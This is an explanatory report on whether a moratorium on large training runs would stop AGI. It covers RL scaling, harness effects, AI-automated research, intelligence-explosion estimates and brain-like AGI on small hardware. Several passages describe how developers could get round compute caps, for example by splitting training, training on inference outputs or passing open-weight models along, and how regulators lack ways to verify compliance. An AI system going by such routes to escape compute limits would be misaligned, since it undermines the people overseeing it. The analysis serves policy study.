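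Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They hope the rules would do little damage outside AI but admit that they might have to be fairly broad within it. Over several decades, broad rules could do substantial harm, because a more efficient training method can help a medical model as much as a general one, and scientists often can't tell in advance which use will matter.

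The rules would also be hard to enforce. Seven of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list came from academic groups, and the list includes work from the United States, China, Britain, Germany, Canada and Singapore. The original Transformer experiments could easily run on a cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, so inspectors might find no physical evidence until someone used the forbidden method in a monitored run.

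Some critics fear that governments would abuse these powers. Scher and colleagues concede that tracking researchers, monitoring training and gathering chips in central facilities could all help an authoritarian state. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people might control a superintelligence. They also note that the United States already limits publication of nuclear research, and they suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers, transparency and control shared between countries. This reply is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is a real prospect during the life of the agreement, since anyone who doubts that would be accepting the surveillance for much less benefit.

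Restrictions would probably work best against steady progress, which depends on thousands of people publishing results and building on each other's work. Secrecy and the risk of prosecution would make this kind of progress much slower. Restrictions would be least reliable against a small group with one very good idea, which could produce the kind of sudden jump that MIRI fears.

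## How much more capable could existing models become without a new large training run?

If pre-training stopped today, developers could still make the best existing models considerably more capable. They could fine-tune them, train them further with reinforcement learning (RL), let them reason for longer, connect them to better tools, and help them keep better track of earlier work. In 2023, one such technique often raised test scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and sometimes more than a twentyfold increase would have. But today's models already use most of those techniques, so further gains would have to come from new ones or from much more RL. The gains from RL shrink as a run gets longer and depend partly on how good the model was after pre-training.

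### Measuring improvements in training compute

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, since ten points on a maths exam may represent much more progress than ten points on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, dealt with this by converting each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain (CEG). The CEG is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement:

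CEG = training compute needed without the technique ÷ training compute actually used

In one experiment, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote 100 answers to each maths problem, and a fine-tuned copy of it chose the answer most likely to be right. This did better than a 175-billion-parameter version without the extra step. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) was over 26. Fine-tuning the copy took only about 0.05 per cent of the compute used in pre-training, but answering each problem then took about 200 times as much compute.

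| Technique | CEG | One-off cost, as a share of pre-training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to work step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on maths | 0.05% | 200 times |
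| Software that has the model write, test and revise code (LATS) | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully prepared scientific text (Minerva) | About 5 on science, over 67 on hard maths | 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning and RL from human preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Davidson and his co-authors took these figures from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single one. A high CEG can mean that a technique works well, or only that extra training compute barely raises scores on that test. InstructGPT's huge figure is based on which answers people preferred, and its training rewarded it for producing such answers. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning relied on a large model trained on too little data for its size, and a check with other models gave much lower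 results.

The gains also shouldn't be multiplied together, because many of the techniques help with only one kind of work, and Davidson and colleagues suspect that those aimed at the same task overlap. They judged that the techniques combined could cheaply match the effect of 10 to 100 times as much pre-training. That is far less than the factor of 10,000 that Davidson guessed lies between partial and full automation, though it would cover the bottom of his range. A developer with a 2026 model also can't get the 2023 gains again, since tools, step-by-step reasoning and training on human preferences are now standard.

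The biggest addition since then is the reasoning model, which learns through RL to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on three science and maths tests. Post-training can also make up for a smaller pre-training run. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

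### How far reinforcement learning can take a fixed model

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time measuring how performance grows during RL. They mainly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems, and tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. Its scores followed an S-curve:

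score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL so far, C_mid is the amount needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In one comparison, B was about 2 for the team's best method. At that value, a run using twice C_mid achieves 80 per cent of the possible gain and one using four times C_mid achieves 94 per cent, after which further RL of the same kind adds very little. A curve fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the second half.

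Better methods can raise the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 per cent of problems solved, and letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised it. Researchers could keep finding improvements like these during a ban on pre-training. But a larger model had a much higher ceiling, and it outperformed the smaller one using a sixth as much RL compute.

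More pre-training also makes RL work faster. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on records of human chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles. Until performance levelled off, each tenfold increase in RL compute raised a model's score by about the same number of points. Models pre-trained on more games generally gained more from each increase. A one-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern in maths. If this holds for frontier models, the best models from before a ban would respond well to RL, but developers could not use more pre-training to give them a better starting point.

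When each further gain from reinforcement learning (RL) takes ten times more compute, the amount needed soon becomes large. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, used 100,000 chip-hours of RL, or 3.75 per cent of its pre-training compute. Ten times as much RL would take over a third of the pre-training compute, and a hundred times as much would take nearly four times the pre-training compute. Frontier companies have already made some of these increases. OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

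It is less clear how well the gains carry over to other work. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models from two families on the same maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. When the team extended two of its runs to almost twice the compute, the model trained only on maths kept improving steadily, while the one trained on maths and code began to level off. Forecasts from the earlier part of the runs were fairly reliable for maths but much less reliable for coding and planning. AGI would need gains in all of these areas, and a developer may have to train for each separately.

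### Longer reasoning and better memory

A developer can also get better results from a model by using more compute to run it. DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote many candidate programs for each coding problem and tested them before submitting a few. According to Davidson and colleagues, a 300-million-parameter version with a million attempts per problem beat a 9-billion-parameter version with a thousand, even though the larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. This works well for programs because a computer can test them. It would help much less with a business plan, because nobody can quickly tell which of a million attempts is good.

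Training can also teach a model to make better use of extra reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on problems that it had failed with brief reasoning but solved with longer reasoning. The model then solved 45.3 per cent of the held-out problems it had previously failed with brief reasoning, compared with 40.6 per cent after training on problems it could already solve.

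The software around a model, called a harness, can make a much bigger difference. It determines what the model sees and what happens to its replies. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's September 2026 model under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long, which is called compaction. The costs below are for the whole test.

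| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, raising effort from medium to high added 16 points, but the next two steps added only about 4 and 3. Low effort scored worse than none, so more reasoning doesn't always help. The whole test cost less at higher effort, perhaps because Astra wasted fewer moves. But ARC Prize paid human testers about $12.78 per game before bonuses, so even Astra's cheapest run cost as much as about 1,350 human attempts.

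Astra had the same parameters in both harnesses, so extra training explains none of the difference between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. Anyone who tested it only in the Standard harness would have badly underestimated its capabilities. A government deciding which existing models people may keep using during a moratorium could make the same mistake.

But the better harness mostly restored the conditions that the models were built for, so the gap doesn't show that better software could add 37 points to any model. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while Sol produced a sixth as much output. Without them, Sol had to work out the game afresh at every move and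 gradually lost access to its oldest moves. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and uses both settings in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, so its customers already had the benefit.

Some news coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score, unlike Astra's, came from the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, a bigger difference than changing the harness made to Astra's score. A complete halt to training after Sol would have prevented that improvement, although the scores can't show how much of it came from pre-training.

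The test also provides little evidence about memory over long periods. Compaction gives a model a summary of what it has done but doesn't change its parameters. That is enough for a puzzle game with fixed rules, but may not be for a job that takes a person months to learn. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the test's games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

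### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring them out?

If RL only makes a model more reliable at things it could already sometimes do, pre-training sets a limit on what developers could achieve during a ban. If RL can teach new abilities, the limit is much looser. Researchers usually investigate this by giving the model from before RL, called the base model, many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

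1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt has about a 47 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, and will almost certainly succeed within 1,024.

Tests of this kind give good evidence that much of the ability is already in the base model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that the base model already contained all the lines of reasoning found after RL, and that it lost some others during RL. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school-level maths problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved every one of them within 64 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that RL on very few problems, even a single one, greatly improved maths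 performance, though one problem can hardly teach a model much mathematics.

There are also clear exceptions. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter model never fully solved in 128 attempts. After several stages of RL, it solved all of them. In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles RL mostly strengthened moves the model was already likely to choose. On hard puzzles, it also strengthened correct moves that had previously had less than a 5 per cent chance of being chosen, along with some wrong moves. In the 29-problem test, accuracy rose from 30 to 41 per cent when the researchers restarted a run that seemed to have levelled off and continued it for 2,000 steps. They consider this a modest but genuine improvement in reasoning.

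Cheng and colleagues found both effects in the same set of experiments. After RL, their models usually did better on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when given 1,024 attempts, especially in maths. On a planning task that the base model rarely solved, however, RL raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. One model used fewer approaches per question after RL, but 12.7 per cent of its answers followed an approach that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at that question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model lacked an approach. In the team's mathematical model, RL can widen or narrow the range of problems solved just by changing how often a model uses strategies it already has.

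*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, finds that about two-thirds of the maths and coding studies it covers mainly report better results on the first attempt, while about a third report that reinforcement learning widened the range of problems a model could solve. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that the outcome also varies with the task and the size of the model, and warns that tests with many attempts are sensitive to how researchers generate the answers.

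The evidence favours the view that RL mostly brings out existing ability, at least in short runs. This limits a developer less than it seems to, because on long tasks better reliability can amount to a new ability. A model that gets each step of a 50-step task right 90 per cent of the time will complete the whole task about once in 200 attempts. If RL raises its reliability to 99 per cent per step, it will succeed about 60 per cent of the time without having learned any new step.

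Skills that the base model lacks altogether are a firmer limit. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning could add missing basic skills in retrieval and reasoning only if it ran for about as long as pre-training. Fine-tuning for that long amounts to more pre-training, which a cap on large runs would probably prevent. A moratorium would therefore delay AGI most if today's models lack something basic, such as the ability to keep learning on the job.

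### Why reinforcement learning is hard to cap

Amodei predicted that post-training could soon use more compute than pre-training, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*. A law that limited only pre-training would then cover less than half of a model's training compute. MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would cover the rest. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero would have used about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, over the limit. Chips often run slower than that during RL, so the true figure may be under the limit.

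That limit would be very tight for the largest models. Many of the low-compute techniques from 2023 used less than one per cent of pre-training compute, but one per cent of Grok 4's estimated training compute is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, fifty times what MIRI would allow.

Developers could try to get round the limit by splitting training into smaller updates. Ten updates of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each be legal if the law counted them separately, but would total nine times the limit. A cumulative limit would prevent this, but inspectors would need to know which earlier model each new one came from. That would be especially difficult to trace for models whose parameters anyone can download, because one group could train a model a little further and pass it on to the next.

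The law would also have to define which computation counts. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so if a model trains on everything it generates, a cap that counted only training would miss a quarter of the total. If a developer generates sixteen attempts and trains on only the best, the cap would miss about 84 per cent. The developer could also produce the attempts during ordinary commercial use and later fine-tune the model on the successful ones. Counting all inference would include this computation, but it would also limit ordinary use of AI.

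Regulators would struggle to check the totals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that companies report themselves. None has an independent way to tell whether a developer has used fine-tuning to get round a threshold. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power and network use with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

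Better harnesses and longer reasoning involve no training, so even a perfectly enforced cap on training would not affect them. Aguirre's separate limit on running speed would restrict them only on very large clusters.

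## Could AI systems do the missing research during a pause?

If a moratorium stopped large training runs but permitted inference, existing models could work as AI researchers throughout. At the end of 2026, they can do much of the engineering in AI research, but the best independent evidence suggests that they can't yet answer an open research question by themselves. If a pause began now, human researchers would have fast assistants. If it began after models could do AI research without humans, a company could run millions of copies to look for better algorithms, and nobody knows whether their progress would then slow down or keep speeding up.

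### The feedback loop

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and a model that can do everything its human researchers do. It runs many copies of the model to look for better methods. When one finds a way to halve the computation each copy needs, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips. The larger group does more research and may find the next improvement sooner. A method that made each copy better at research would have a similar effect. If this process keeps getting faster without new hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

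Improvements also get harder to find, because researchers find the easiest ones first. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compare the two effects using a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the work ever done in the field). They say software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

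Their example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run two AI researchers. The table shows what happens next if each doubling takes 3 times as many papers as the last, and if it takes only 1.5 times as many.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (3 times as many each time) | Time taken | Papers needed (1.5 times as many each time) | Time taken |
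|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 months | 6.8 | 0.8 months |

If each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the work grows faster than the number of AI researchers, so each doubling takes 50 per cent longer and r is about 0.6. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, it takes three-quarters as long and r is about 1.7. The arithmetic then gives infinitely many doublings within eight months, though in reality progress would slow as the software approached the limits of the chips. For any value of r, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

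### Could it happen without new chips?

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared how fast algorithms improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. In image recognition, the median estimate is 1.4, with a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. After allowing for better post-training and new capabilities, which these figures mostly leave out, they guessed r for AI as a whole was between 1 and 4.

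All of that progress happened while researchers had a growing supply of chips. Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. They gave a 30 to 60 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion if nobody intervened and hardware stopped growing once AI could do all AI research.

They reduced the estimate mainly because experiments need compute. A million AI researchers might have a million ideas but only enough chips to test a few. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute experiments need, and that a large supply of AI labour could design tests more carefully, catch bugs beforehand and stop each run as soon as the result was clear. They also note that OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Many past innovations came from small experiments, which supports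 this reply. But Eth and Davidson also point out that hardware growth may have kept making easy discoveries available, because researchers could be the first to try ideas at each new scale. That supply of easy discoveries would end if hardware stopped growing.

Training time could also slow the loop. If each new generation of AI researchers takes months to train, progress can't happen in days, however quickly the current generation thinks. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion more than prevent it, because developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90 per cent as long as the last, any number of generations would fit into 20 months, or into eight months if each took 75 per cent as long.

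A compute cap would make training time less of an obstacle. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed could complete a run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. The difficulty would be using so little compute to train an AI that is good enough at research.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Eth and Davidson had to guess how much a shortage of experiments would matter. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and chips, which describes how easily a company can replace one with the other. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing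 unless the chips increase too.

The price of computation fell steeply compared with wages over those years, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. In Whitfill and Wu's simplest model, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour and compute can easily replace each other. Their other model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share on compute, as would be expected if their researchers couldn't do without it. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

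The answer therefore depends on the choice of model. With an elasticity above 1, a software intelligence explosion is possible if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. With an elasticity below 1, an explosion would happen only if algorithmic improvements became easier to find as algorithms got better. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

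Their data can't settle which model is right. They had only 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for the compute each company used on research. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same every year, although that number is one of the two inputs in the second model. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio is doubtful even for OpenAI, because the "training" spending in press reports includes many experiments.

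A cap would affect even the second model. If the largest legal run stopped growing, a company could run more experiments at that size than it can now run at the frontier. But this gain would happen only once. With a fixed number of chips, the number of full-sized experiments would also stay fixed, and additional AI researchers would soon have to wait for chips.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

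Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists addressed this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (extra research per index point) × (index points from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research inputs. It is set to 1 because both had roughly tripled each year. The last term is set to 6.5, which means that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. For the product of the three terms to exceed 1, the middle term must be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. A model that scores one point higher must therefore make AI research at least about 15 per cent more productive.

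Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent a point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, but seem to be getting stronger.

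This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. Ho's catch-up figure probably overstates what AI researchers could achieve without larger models to learn from, and research inputs may have grown faster than threefold. But the estimate is too close to the threshold to rule out an acceleration within a few more generations of models.

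The newest estimate is just as inconclusive. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli separates two ways that AI progress helps AI research. Models can do a larger share of the tasks (capability), and they get more work out of each chip on the tasks they can already do (efficiency). In his model, a software intelligence explosion requires a return above 1 on both. He estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, the latter with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations. It never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurs in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

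Tadepalli models only whether AI labour can replace human labour, and leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training. A moratorium would create those shortages, so his 49 per cent figure isn't a forecast for one.

An experiment by METR gives a reason to expect less from current models. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, people had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. METR then let six AI models try to improve a recent record, with up to $10,000 each for computation. They found some improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that their progress almost stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Running more copies of a model that has stopped finding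 improvements may add very little. But the human contributors also spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and a model with better judgement might keep making progress for longer.

### How much AI research do models do already?

Anthropic says that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used internal records, including Slack messages, to rate the work on a scale from 0 to 5 devised by Epoch AI, on which "leads" is level 4. Anthropic rated over 90 per cent of the work at level 3 or above, where AI at least collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction. It rated none at level 5, where AI finds the problem, solves it and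 puts the solution to use without human involvement.

The index measures how AI takes part in the work, which may differ from how much AI speeds it up. There is no standard method for making such ratings, and using AI to judge AI-generated work carries risk, as Anthropic acknowledges in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The rise since February is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the 26 per cent figure could be much too high or much too low.

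OpenAI also relied on its own measurements when it announced in September that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people continued to set priorities and choose which results to pursue. OpenAI says researchers are running more experiments than ever, but agents can't account for all of the increase because the company's supply of compute has grown too.

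There is much less independent evidence, and it is less favourable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, gave agents the central questions of two good papers that were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute, and the researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. Using unpublished papers makes this a better test than most, although two papers are a very small sample.

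Together, these results suggest that agents can now build and run an experiment that someone has described, but are much weaker at working out which experiment would answer the question. Another of Anthropic's own figures, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests that this may be changing. In April 2026 the company's Mythos Preview model made better choices than human researchers in 64 per cent of comparisons, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. Amodei thinks models may soon be able to build their own successors, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A treaty meant to take effect before AI research is automated could therefore come too late if it took two years to negotiate.

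### Starting the pause before or after automation

A ban on large training runs would interrupt the loop in which AI systems find better algorithms and developers use them to train better AI researchers. AI systems could still discover new methods, but developers could only use them to train new models below the cap. Developers could also make the existing model run more efficiently, improve its harness and fine-tune it within whatever limits applied. Some of these gains, such as those from faster code, would soon run out.

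If people still had to do part of the research when the pause began, their share of the work would limit how much the AI systems could add. Tadepalli's model gives the largest possible increase in research effort, even with unlimited AI labour, as

(share of tasks that only people can do)^(−2.6)

The exponent comes from his assumption about how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others. If AI could do half of the tasks, research effort could rise at most about sixfold. If it could do nine-tenths, the limit would be about 370-fold. These figures don't account for shortages of experiments and would change a lot with a different exponent, but they show that starting a pause slightly earlier could greatly lower the limit. Anthropic's 26 per cent can't simply go into the formula, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads.

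If the pause began after full automation, the number of automated researchers could be enormous. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a frontier model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. A ban on large training runs would free the chips reserved for them to run these copies. When new security rules restricted work on Astra in August, OpenAI's other models took up about 85 per cent of the computing capacity freed from Astra's RL runs within a week, which suggests that a company would reassign its chips quickly.

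The first systems able to do all AI research may need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. If so, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Later efficiency gains would reduce the computation needed.

Even a loop that is slowing down could defeat the purpose of a pause. Eth and Davidson describe a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in under a year. They consider this roughly comparable to the current yearly growth in frontier AI from software and hardware combined, and warn anyone planning a pause around the time of full automation to allow for it. Their calculation assumes that developers can freely train new models, so progress under a strict cap would probably be slower.

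The result would also depend on whether the moratorium limited the total compute used for experiments. A cap only on the size of each run would still let a large company run many experiments, and AI researchers could make good use of them. If governments also restricted the total, progress would depend on how well labour can replace experiments. It might slow only moderately if Whitfill and Wu's first estimate is right, and nearly stop if their second is. Cunningham and colleagues add that people or AI systems facing a long shortage of compute might look for algorithms that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Data from years of rapid growth in compute may therefore make the shortage look more restrictive than it would be.

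Faster research wouldn't necessarily lead to AGI. AI systems improve most easily at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to start accelerating in such narrow abilities than in AI as a whole. AI-run research might produce systems that are very good at improving algorithms but still can't learn an unfamiliar job, unless they also find an algorithm that solves that problem.

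A moratorium that began after AI research was automated would therefore have to restrict what existing models do, as Scher and colleagues accept. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research is a very mild restriction of this kind. A company that wanted to comply with a stricter rule could probably monitor its own agents. Anthropic says it already runs an automated check on every action of about 30,000 research and engineering agents. Inspectors would find it much harder to know what a downloaded model was doing on someone else's chips, because AI research can look like any other programming.

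## Could a different kind of learning system reach AGI on a small computer?

In principle it could. The human brain achieves general intelligence on about 20 watts, after taking in a tiny fraction of the text that a language model is trained on. If someone found an algorithm that learned as efficiently on ordinary chips, a compute cap would do little to stop them from developing AGI. But nobody has built such a general learner, and existing small systems are good only at narrow tasks. Researchers disagree about whether the algorithm would run on a gaming PC or need thousands of chips, and they have little basis for predicting when anyone will find it.

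### Byrnes's case for a gaming PC

Steve Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to work like the brain, makes the fullest case that a small computer could be enough for AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, published in June 2025, he argues that the brain has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million similar units. Byrnes thinks they all run roughly the same learning algorithm, which starts out knowing almost nothing. The instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet this one brain design let people invent farming, science and rockets.

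Byrnes believes that language models will never found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, no matter how large developers make them. He doesn't defend this belief in the essay. If it is wrong, language models might reach AGI before anyone finds his alternative.

He had already estimated how fast a computer would need to be in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He begins with Carlsmith's count of the signals between neurons but chooses lower values:

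(10^13 to 10^14 signals per second) × 1 FLOP per signal = 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s

Carlsmith allowed for up to 10^15 signals a second and 100 FLOP for each. Byrnes thinks even his own figure is too high, because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for a chip instead of simulating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but it takes far longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. He guesses this would reduce the compute needed by another factor of 100, but doesn't justify the number.

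He therefore treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a cautious upper limit. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, can do about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes gave a 75 per cent chance that a PC with one of these cards could run an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, once people had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient.

Memory is a weaker part of Byrnes's case. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information. After a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, about four times the memory of an RTX 4090. He kept his original probabilities, and he thinks a mind uses only a small part of its memory at any moment.

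For a moratorium, the compute needed for training matters more. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to need a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is a fiftieth of MIRI's cap. He also thinks one gaming card could do the training, perhaps in many months. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because an RTX 4090 at top speed would take more than seven years to perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. At 40 per cent of top speed, that is roughly 5 × 10^21 FLOP. MIRI's draft would allow both the cluster and the run without monitoring.

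These low figures depend on training taking little more compute than running the trained system, as is the case for people. By the age of 20, an engineer's brain has done only about 20 times as much computation as it will do in the next year of work. Byrnes cites an estimate that this ratio is several hundred million for language models, and says he has no great explanation for the difference. Jacob Cannell, who has also written about brain-like AI, argues that training would take about 1,000 graphics cards because of the memory it needs.

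### Yudkowsky's lower figures

Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that far less hardware might be enough. In an exchange that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky said a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human researchers eventually got AGI to work on a home computer from 1995, though he thought it might take them a hundred or a thousand years.

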